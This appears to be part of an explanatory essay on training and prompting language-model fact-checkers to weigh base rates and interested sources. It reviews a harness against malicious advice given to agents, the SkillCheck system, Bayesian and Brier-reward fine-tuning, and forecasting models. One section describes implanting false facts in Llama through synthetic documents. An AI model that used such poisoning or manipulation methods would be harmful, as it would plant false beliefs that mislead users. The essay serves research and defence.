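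It would usually ignore good advice too. The average rating for good advice was 0.54, which raises λ from 0.5 to only about 0.57. In the shopping and code tasks, where the model makes a single decision, λ can reach at most 0.75. A model with a τ of 0.7 will therefore follow advice it disagrees with only if it rates the action at about 0.9 or more, and a model with a τ of 0.8 will never follow such advice.

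Robinson and colleagues compared the harness with an "awareness prompt", which told the models that a recommendation could be helpful or manipulative and that they should follow it only if they believed it was correct. They also tried fixed values of τ.

| Set-up | Tasks solved with malicious advice | Tasks solved with good advice |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 31% | 91% |
| Awareness prompt | 49% | 76% |
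| Harness, τ set to each model's own success rate | 67% | 74% |
| Harness, τ = 0.5 | 53% | 76% |
| Harness, τ = 0.8 | 68% | 66% |

Without any advice, the models solved 71% of the tasks. The harness nearly restored that rate under malicious advice, and it beat the awareness prompt for every model. But good advice had raised the rate by 20 points, and the harness kept only about 3 of those points. Robinson and colleagues say it largely retains the benefits of benevolent influence, which their own figures don't support. If half the advisors were malicious, a model with the harness would solve about 70% of the tasks, roughly the same as with no advice.

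Whether to use the harness depends on the share of advisors who are malicious, which is another base rate. Based on the figures in the table, a model solves more tasks with the harness than without it only if more than about 32% of advisors are malicious. If 2% were malicious, the model would solve 90% of tasks without the harness and 74% with it. The harness could still be worthwhile when a single mistake, such as installing a virus, would be very harmful.

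The harness also depends on the quality of the ratings. In a separate test with a puzzle game, the models were worse at recognising bad moves, and the awareness prompt protected them better than the harness did.

These experiments come closer than the others to a test on true claims, because half the advice was good. But the good advisor had nothing to gain, so the study included no honest source with an interest, such as a salesperson who earns a commission on the best deal in the shop. The harness infers an advisor's intentions from whether the advice looks sensible and doesn't use information about incentives.

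That would be a problem for a fact-checker that copied the design and replaced "how good is this action?" with "how plausible is this claim?" If a source reported four true but unlikely stories, each rated −0.5, its λ would fall from 0.5 to 0.28. The harness gets no information about outcomes, so λ would stay low even after reporters confirmed all four. A fact-checking version would also need to update on outcomes. Separating the tasks could still be useful, since the article's details can't sway a model that rates the claim without reading the article.

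### Written routines from human fact-checkers

Professional fact-checkers deal every day with true and false claims from people with a stake in them, and their guidelines reflect this. Chen and colleagues built the SkillCheck system from the guidelines of Agence France-Presse (AFP). They gave Claude Opus 4.7 two AFP documents, a stylebook and an account of how the agency works. The model rewrote the parts about finding and judging evidence as a "skill", made up of a short guide and ten reference files. At each step, the agent reads the guide and a list of the files, then loads only the files it needs.

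Four of the files bear directly on interested sources and missing evidence. The paper lists the subjects of the rules without giving their wording.

| File | What its rules cover |
|---|---|
| Source credibility | Four tiers of source reliability, and how to treat denials, expert citations and earlier fact-checks |
| Cross-verification | How to tell whether sources are independent, and what to do when they conflict |
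| Sufficiency of evidence | How much weight evidence deserves, how to treat its absence, and when to stop searching |
| Confirmation bias | A compulsory search for counter-evidence, and a self-check before the verdict |

A checker needs such rules to handle denials. A manufacturer accused of faking safety tests will probably deny it whether or not it did so. If 90% of guilty companies and 95% of innocent ones issue a denial (invented figures), the likelihood ratio is about 0.95 and the denial changes almost nothing. A checker that counted the denial as counter-evidence would dismiss the inspector's accusation because of a statement the company had an obvious reason to make. The rules on independence guard against the mistake Erdely made at *Rolling Stone*, where several apparent sources all went back to Jackie.

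Chen and colleagues compared SkillCheck with DEFAME, the same agent without the skill. They tested both on 491 claims from the AVeriTeC benchmark with a fixed collection of documents, and on 199 claims with open web search.

| Model | AVeriTeC: plain agent | AVeriTeC: with skill | Open web: plain agent | Open web: with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 74.8% | 54.5% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.4% | 74.2% | 39.7% | 46.7% |
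| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.9% | 76.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 66.9% | 69.1% | 56.4% | 62.9% |

The gain on AVeriTeC was statistically significant for every model except Qwen. The skill made GPT-4o about six times as expensive to run, at 7 cents per claim, because the model had to read the files. GPT-4o mini with the skill cost less than half a cent and still beat plain GPT-4o.

AFP's original documents helped the agent much less than the rewritten version did. They raised accuracy by only 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 1.2 for GPT-4o mini. Chen and colleagues think this is because the originals mix general principles with procedures meant for people.

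Most of the improvement came from better searching. When the agent used the skill only while looking for evidence, accuracy on AVeriTeC rose by 3 points for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Using it for the verdict as well added 1 to 1.8 points. One claim was that President Trump had made vaccines voluntary instead of mandatory. Without the skill, the agent found that Trump had encouraged vaccination and that the military had a mandate, and called the evidence conflicting. With the skill, it looked for Trump's own statements and orders, learned that state and local governments are mainly responsible for public health, and correctly answered "refuted". Asking who would do something includes asking whether they have the power to do it, which the agent could look up in this case.

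The gain would probably be smaller for a fabrication that nobody has refuted, because a better search would have no refutation to find. The rules on absent evidence would matter more there, but they leave a lot to the model's judgment. In two of the paper's examples, SkillCheck failed to find a good enough source, yet it answered "refuted" for Amy Coney Barrett's supposed remark and "not enough information" for the claim that 52% of Nigerians live in urban areas. The paper does not explain the difference.

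The Nigerian claim is also the closest the paper comes to a true claim from an interested source. SkillCheck found the 52% figure in a speech by Nigeria's president, Muhammadu Buhari, but did not accept it without independent data. A president has some interest in his country's numbers, so the caution was reasonable, but here it led to the wrong verdict.

One case can't show how often this happens. AVeriTeC's claims come from fact-checking organisations, and some are surely true statements by people with something to gain, but Chen and colleagues do not report accuracy on those separately. Macro F1, which gives each verdict equal weight, rose for every model, by 1.5 to 6.3 points on AVeriTeC. That is some evidence that the models did not simply become more suspicious of every claim, since a checker that just answered "refuted" more often would usually score lower on the true ones. Researchers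 could test this more directly by comparing the two agents on the benchmark's true claims whose speakers had something to gain.

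## Training models to weigh priors and sources

A guide such as SkillCheck's works only while it is in the model's input. Fine-tuning changes the numbers inside the model by training it further on new examples. Most of the relevant experiments used flights, sports matches or forecasting questions instead of unconfirmed stories, so their value for a fact-checker depends on which part of the skill the training teaches and whether that part carries over to such stories.

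### Imitating a Bayesian reasoner

One way to teach a model to update on evidence is to have it copy a program that does this correctly. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this at Google, using a flight-booking game. In each of five rounds, a simulated customer considers three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The model recommends one, and the customer then reveals which flight they prefer. The customer never gives reasons, so the model has to work out their tastes from these choices.

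The program, called the Bayesian Assistant, starts by treating all 624 possible customers as equally likely. After each choice, it uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the customers who would have chosen that flight. After five rounds it picks the customer's favourite 81% of the time, compared with 47% for people and 33% for random guessing.

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on ten conversations per simulated customer. One version of each model learned from the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its many wrong guesses. Another learned from an "oracle" that always recommended the right flight. The table gives accuracy after five rounds.

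| Model | Before fine-tuning | Trained on the right answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

A likely reason the guesses worked better is that they follow from the evidence. Early in a conversation, the right answer depends on tastes the customer hasn't revealed yet, so a model trained to copy that answer learns to be certain without grounds. Training data for a fact-checker could have the same problem. If the inspector's accusation against the manufacturer turned out to be true, the oracle's label would be "true", while the Bayesian label would be "13% likely on this evidence".

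The skill carried over to similar tasks. Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% on hotel recommendations and from 54% to 73% on real products from a web shop, although it had been fine-tuned on neither task. Training directly on the shopping data worked even better.

However, the game teaches updating without teaching base rates. Suppose nine in ten real customers are bargain-hunters, the rest are in a hurry, and a customer's first choice would suit both types equally well. The Bayesian Assistant would give each type the same probability, while someone who knew the base rate would give 90% to the bargain-hunter and 10% to the person in a hurry. When 500 people played the customers, the models did well from the first round even without fine-tuning. Qiu and colleagues think this is because the models already expected people to like cheap flights.

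The game also has no liars, because a simulated customer's choices always reflect their tastes. A fact-checker, however, has to estimate how likely a source would be to tell the same story if it were false.

In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a summary for Google Research, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) suggest that models can internalise "the core principles of Bayesian inference". Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested this on the fine-tuned Gemma models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. They trained small programs called probes to read the Bayesian Assistant's probabilities from a model's internal numbers. The probes recovered these probabilities more accurately from the model trained on guesses than from the one trained on right answers. Copying the first model's internal beliefs into the second improved the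 second's recommendations, but they were still worse than the first's.

The evidence is mixed on whether the model reasons from these beliefs. When Tsvilodub and colleagues inserted a different prior into the model trained on guesses, its recommendations changed only partly. The accuracy of a model's decoded beliefs also did not predict how closely its choices followed the Bayesian Assistant's.

Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used much more varied material. A language model generated about 15,000 short scenarios about sports, healthcare and general subjects, such as a player who wins consistently but loses one match. For each scenario, it also wrote a small program modeling how hidden facts, such as the player's strength, produce the results. Running the program gave a probability for every possible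 answer, and the researchers fine-tuned small models to reproduce the full distribution. Models trained only on sports also improved on healthcare, and training on all three subjects helped further.

This method could come closer to a fact-checker's skill, because the programs could model accusations, with a base rate for the offence and a rate of false reports for each kind of source. But the "correct" answers depend on assumptions that a language model made up. If a program sets the share of manufacturers that fake their tests at 5%, the fine-tuned model will learn 5%, whatever the real rate. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave answers further from the programs' answers than an 8-billion-parameter model did before fine-tuning, which suggests that the score partly measures agreement with those assumptions.

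### Why a Brier reward favours honest probabilities

Training on real outcomes can correct a bad prior. In reinforcement learning, a model answers each question several times, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. Developers who want accurate probabilities can use the Brier score as a penalty. If the model states a probability *q* that a claim is true, its penalty is (1 − q)² when the claim is true and q² when it is false.

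Suppose the model's evidence justifies 13% for the inspector's accusation. These are the penalties for four possible answers:

| Stated probability | Penalty if true | Penalty if false | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.130 |
| 13% | 0.757 | 0.017 | 0.113 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.142 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 |

The honest answer has the lowest average penalty. In general, if the chance that the claim is true is *p*, then

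average penalty = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

A strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, gives a model its best expected score only when the probability it states equals the share of similar claims that prove true. Training with such a rule pushes the stated probability towards that share, even though nobody tells the model what the share is. A reward for being on the right side of 50% would treat 0% and 49% alike, so the model would have no reason to say 13% when 13% of similar claims prove true.

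*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) found that a standard training method made its model far too certain, because the method divides the rewards for each question by how much they vary. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and the model answers 0% once and 10% once. Under squared-error scoring, the 0% answer scores 0.01 better when the event doesn't happen, which is nine times in ten. The 10% answer scores 0.19 better the one time in ten that it does, so it is better on average. After the division, the size of these margins no longer matters, so training favours 0%, the answer that scores better more often.

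With the division, 39% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many at exactly 0 or 1. Without it, 8% were, though the model sometimes mixed Chinese into its answers or wrote gibberish. A fact-checker trained the standard way, with the division, could learn to call every unlikely story impossible, including the true ones.

### Forecasters trained on settled questions

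Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 generated ones. Each question came with news headlines from before the forecast date. On 1,265 later questions, the model's Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190 when they averaged seven forecasts. OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202, and the market's prices scored 0.151.

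Comparing such models with a forecaster that uses only base rates helps show whether they have learned to use them. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions made from news, 27% of which had ended in "yes", and tested it on 965 others, 28.5% of which had. The first row of the table is calculated from those shares. "Calibration error" is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The last column shows how often a forecaster gave the higher probability to the "yes" question in pairs where one ended in "yes" and the other in "no".

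| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | "Yes" question ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering 27% | 0.204 | 0.015 | 50% |
| Before fine-tuning | 0.186 | 0.110 | 72% |
| Trained with a Brier reward | 0.165 | 0.057 | 75% |
| Trained with a logarithmic reward | 0.165 | 0.043 | 74% |

The fine-tuned models lowered many of their forecasts, which cut calibration error by at least half, but they became only slightly better at telling which events would happen. Much of what they learned was that the events people ask about usually don't happen. Besides this general base rate, a fact-checker needs separate rates for faked safety tests, resignations and miracle cures.

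In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026), a measure of "base rate anchoring" in the model's reasoning rose from 0.09 to 0.50 after training on outcomes, a hint that training can also teach models to use base rates. Supply chain disruptions have regular statistics to learn from, however, and a model can write down a base rate without using it. Sarfati and colleagues found that a forecasting model usually gave the same answer when its reasoning was left blank.

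*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) provides better evidence that calibration carries over to other subjects. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 52,000 questions made from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, also became better calibrated on tests of general knowledge and science. With a Brier-style reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. "Unknown" is sometimes the right answer for a fact-checker, but a model that rarely guesses gets little feedback to learn from. Adding a reward for correct answers cut the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4%.

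Large models may gain less from specialized training. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, the most successful systems in forecasting tournaments have used ordinary models with tools that gather context, apparently without any special training in forecasting.

Training on forecasts could make a fact-checker worse at handling fabrications. The prompt that Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues used told the model to "treat established facts in the context as true". Their articles were genuine, so a model that accepted them earned better rewards. But the forecasters that Zhang and Stadie tested already accepted most invented reports, and more practice on genuine news would not train a model to be warier. Developers could add an invented article to a small share of the training questions. The Brier score would then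 penalize a model for accepting a dramatic report that had no other coverage, and for dismissing genuine reports too readily.

A fact-checker also has to turn accurate probabilities into sensible verdicts. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for stating accurate probabilities about invented data, hailstorms and patients. Its probabilities improved, but the decisions it made in a separate conversation improved much less. Rewarding only decisions improved them much more than the probabilities, which suggests that the model had learned a shortcut to good decisions. Rewarding probabilities and decisions together improved both.

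Whether a fact-checker should flag a story depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly flagging a true story is nine times as bad as missing a false one, the checker should flag only stories that are at least 90% likely to be false. The inspector's accusation is 87% likely to be false, so it should not be flagged.

### Learning which sources to trust

A model may also learn from its training text that some sources are more reliable than others. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this by attaching one random string to documents that helped the model answer questions correctly and another to documents that did not. When they then trained the model on new documents, it made more use of those with the first string.

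The model learned which string to trust without being told, much as a reader judges a source by its track record. A news source is harder to identify than a fixed string, though, because websites change owners, impostors copy their layouts, and anonymous accounts have no track record. A model could also learn to trust whatever reliable sources have in common, such as formal prose, which anyone can imitate.

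*Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan et al., 2024) takes a more direct approach called credibility-aware generation, which trains a model to weigh each document it reads according to a credibility label. This partly addresses the problem in Lu and Zhang's forecasting experiment, where the publisher's name made no difference, but someone other than the model must assign the labels. One label per source would also be too crude, because a manufacturer's press office may be reliable about a product's dimensions but not about whether the company faked its safety tests.

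### Implanting false facts

Training can also change what a model treats as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) implanted 24 false facts in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. For each fact, a language model wrote documents such as news articles and textbooks set in a world where the fact was true. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

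They sorted the facts by plausibility. Some were invented recent events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. Others were technical errors that sound reasonable, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

The models used most of the implanted facts as they would real knowledge. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F was also likely to use that figure in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. The models usually kept their false beliefs when the researchers told them that their training had included something false, or when another model argued against those beliefs for four turns.

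Implausible facts were harder to implant. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Probes could also distinguish such facts from the model's genuine knowledge.

So a model has something like a prior, which makes it resist claims that conflict with much of what it learned earlier. But this mainly protects it against claims that few people would try to pass off as news. A story that a company faked a test or a minister resigned contradicts no basic knowledge, so it resembles the facts that were easy to implant.

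The experiment also used far more text than the few pages about bixonimania, and it doesn't show how little text would be enough. All 40,000 documents came from one process, so a careful reader would have counted them as a single source.

The model had the opposite weakness with events after its knowledge cutoff. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and wrote false versions in which they had not happened. Before any fine-tuning, Llama often favored the false version because that version was more plausible. ChatGPT made the same kind of mistake when it denied that US forces had captured Maduro.

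### Why suitable training data is scarce

To learn the whole skill, a model would need a collection of true and invented claims, recorded before anyone had confirmed or refuted them and later determined to be true or false. Existing collections fall short mainly because models have already seen the answers and because fact-checkers choose which claims to examine.

*TripleFact* (Xu and Yan, 2025) estimates that contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, inflates scores on ordinary fake-news tests by up to 23%. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns of the same problem with forecasting questions that are already settled. Leaked answers also harm training. More than 40% of the questions Chandak and colleagues selected from their generated set contained the answer, and a model trained on the uncleaned questions became worse at forecasting.

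Developers can't solve this by telling a model to forget. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared models told to ignore what they knew about events after a certain date with models that did not have that knowledge. The two behaved differently, and the gap was larger for models trained to reason, even though their written reasoning looked free of later knowledge. Each collection of claims is therefore fully useful only for models whose knowledge ends before the claims do.

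Xu and Yan solved the timing problem with a test that collects claims from the web as they appear, records the model's verdicts, and takes the correct answers from fact-checking sites several days later. The test leaves out every claim that no fact-checker chose to check.

That choice also gives a model the wrong prior. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CANDY*, collected 20,435 claims from Chinese rumour-refutation sites, and 49% of them are false. A model trained on such a mixture would learn to expect falsehood about half the time. If developers know the real proportion, they can correct the model's odds that a claim is false:

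corrected odds = model's odds × (real odds of falsehood ÷ odds of falsehood in training)

Suppose a model trained on a collection in which half the stories are false gives a new story a 90% chance of being false. Where only 2% of stories are false, the corrected probability is 16%. If the model had been trained on claims that were 90% false, like PolitiFact's, the same answer would mean only that the story looked typical of the collection, and the corrected probability would be 2%. The correction assumes that false stories look alike in both places, and that true ones do too. This is less likely to hold when fact-checkers pick true claims that sound doubtful.

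Waiting for the truth to emerge introduces another bias. Suppose small firms face 100 true accusations and 100 false ones. Within a year, reporters confirm 60 of the true ones, but somebody refutes only 10 of the false ones, because few people bother to disprove an obscure story. A collection of settled claims would be 86% true, although half of all the accusations were false. Forecasting has a similar problem, because a question about whether something will happen by December closes early only if it happens. To avoid this, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues tested their model only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

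Developers could borrow this method by turning an accusation into a question that will be settled by a set date, such as "Will the regulator announce a recall of this product by 1 June?" *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a forecasting agent that receives a Brier reward at each forecast date, which would suit a story whose evidence arrives over several weeks. But the accusation could be true even if there is no recall by then, so a model trained this way would learn to predict what regulators do.

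Having a stronger model write the missing labels is risky too, because it may make up corroboration, and a fact-checker trained on its explanations would learn to do the same. In an example from CANDY, a model accepted as true a rumour that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. It cited a police report, but police found that no such case had occurred. Invented facts of this kind were the most common fault in 4,891 flawed explanations that Guo, Yang and colleagues examined.

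### Shortcuts a model could learn

Even with accurate labels, a model will use any pattern that separates true claims from false ones in its training data, even one unrelated to truth. It could learn to distrust a region that fact-checkers examine closely, or informal writing if the true claims came from news agencies and the false ones from social media. If language models wrote the false claims, it could learn to detect machine-written text instead.

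Models can also use names as a shortcut. Xu and Yan give the example of a model that associates Donald Trump with fake news and judges claims about him accordingly. To expose this, they replace real names with invented ones, so that "Pfizer" becomes "VaxGen", and measure how much accuracy falls. A fall doesn't always mean that the model relied on a shortcut, because a company's record is legitimate evidence and replacing the name removes it too.

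A test can also reward the wrong habit. For the fresh claims in TripleFact, Xu and Yan multiply a model's accuracy by the share of its verdicts that cite at least three sources. A checker that correctly accepted a story from a single eyewitness would lose marks for it.

If the training data contained equal numbers of true and false accusations from investors who profit from a falling share price, a model couldn't learn to reject everything they allege, but it also couldn't learn how much to discount their accusations. In the earlier count of 20,100 manufacturers, honest inspectors made 30 true accusations and 200 false ones, while investors made 30 true ones and 2,000 false ones. Cutting each group's accusations to 30 true and 30 false would teach the model that investors are as credible as inspectors.

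Developers would do better to train the model on claims in their natural proportions and save the balanced claims for testing how many of the investors' true accusations it rejects.
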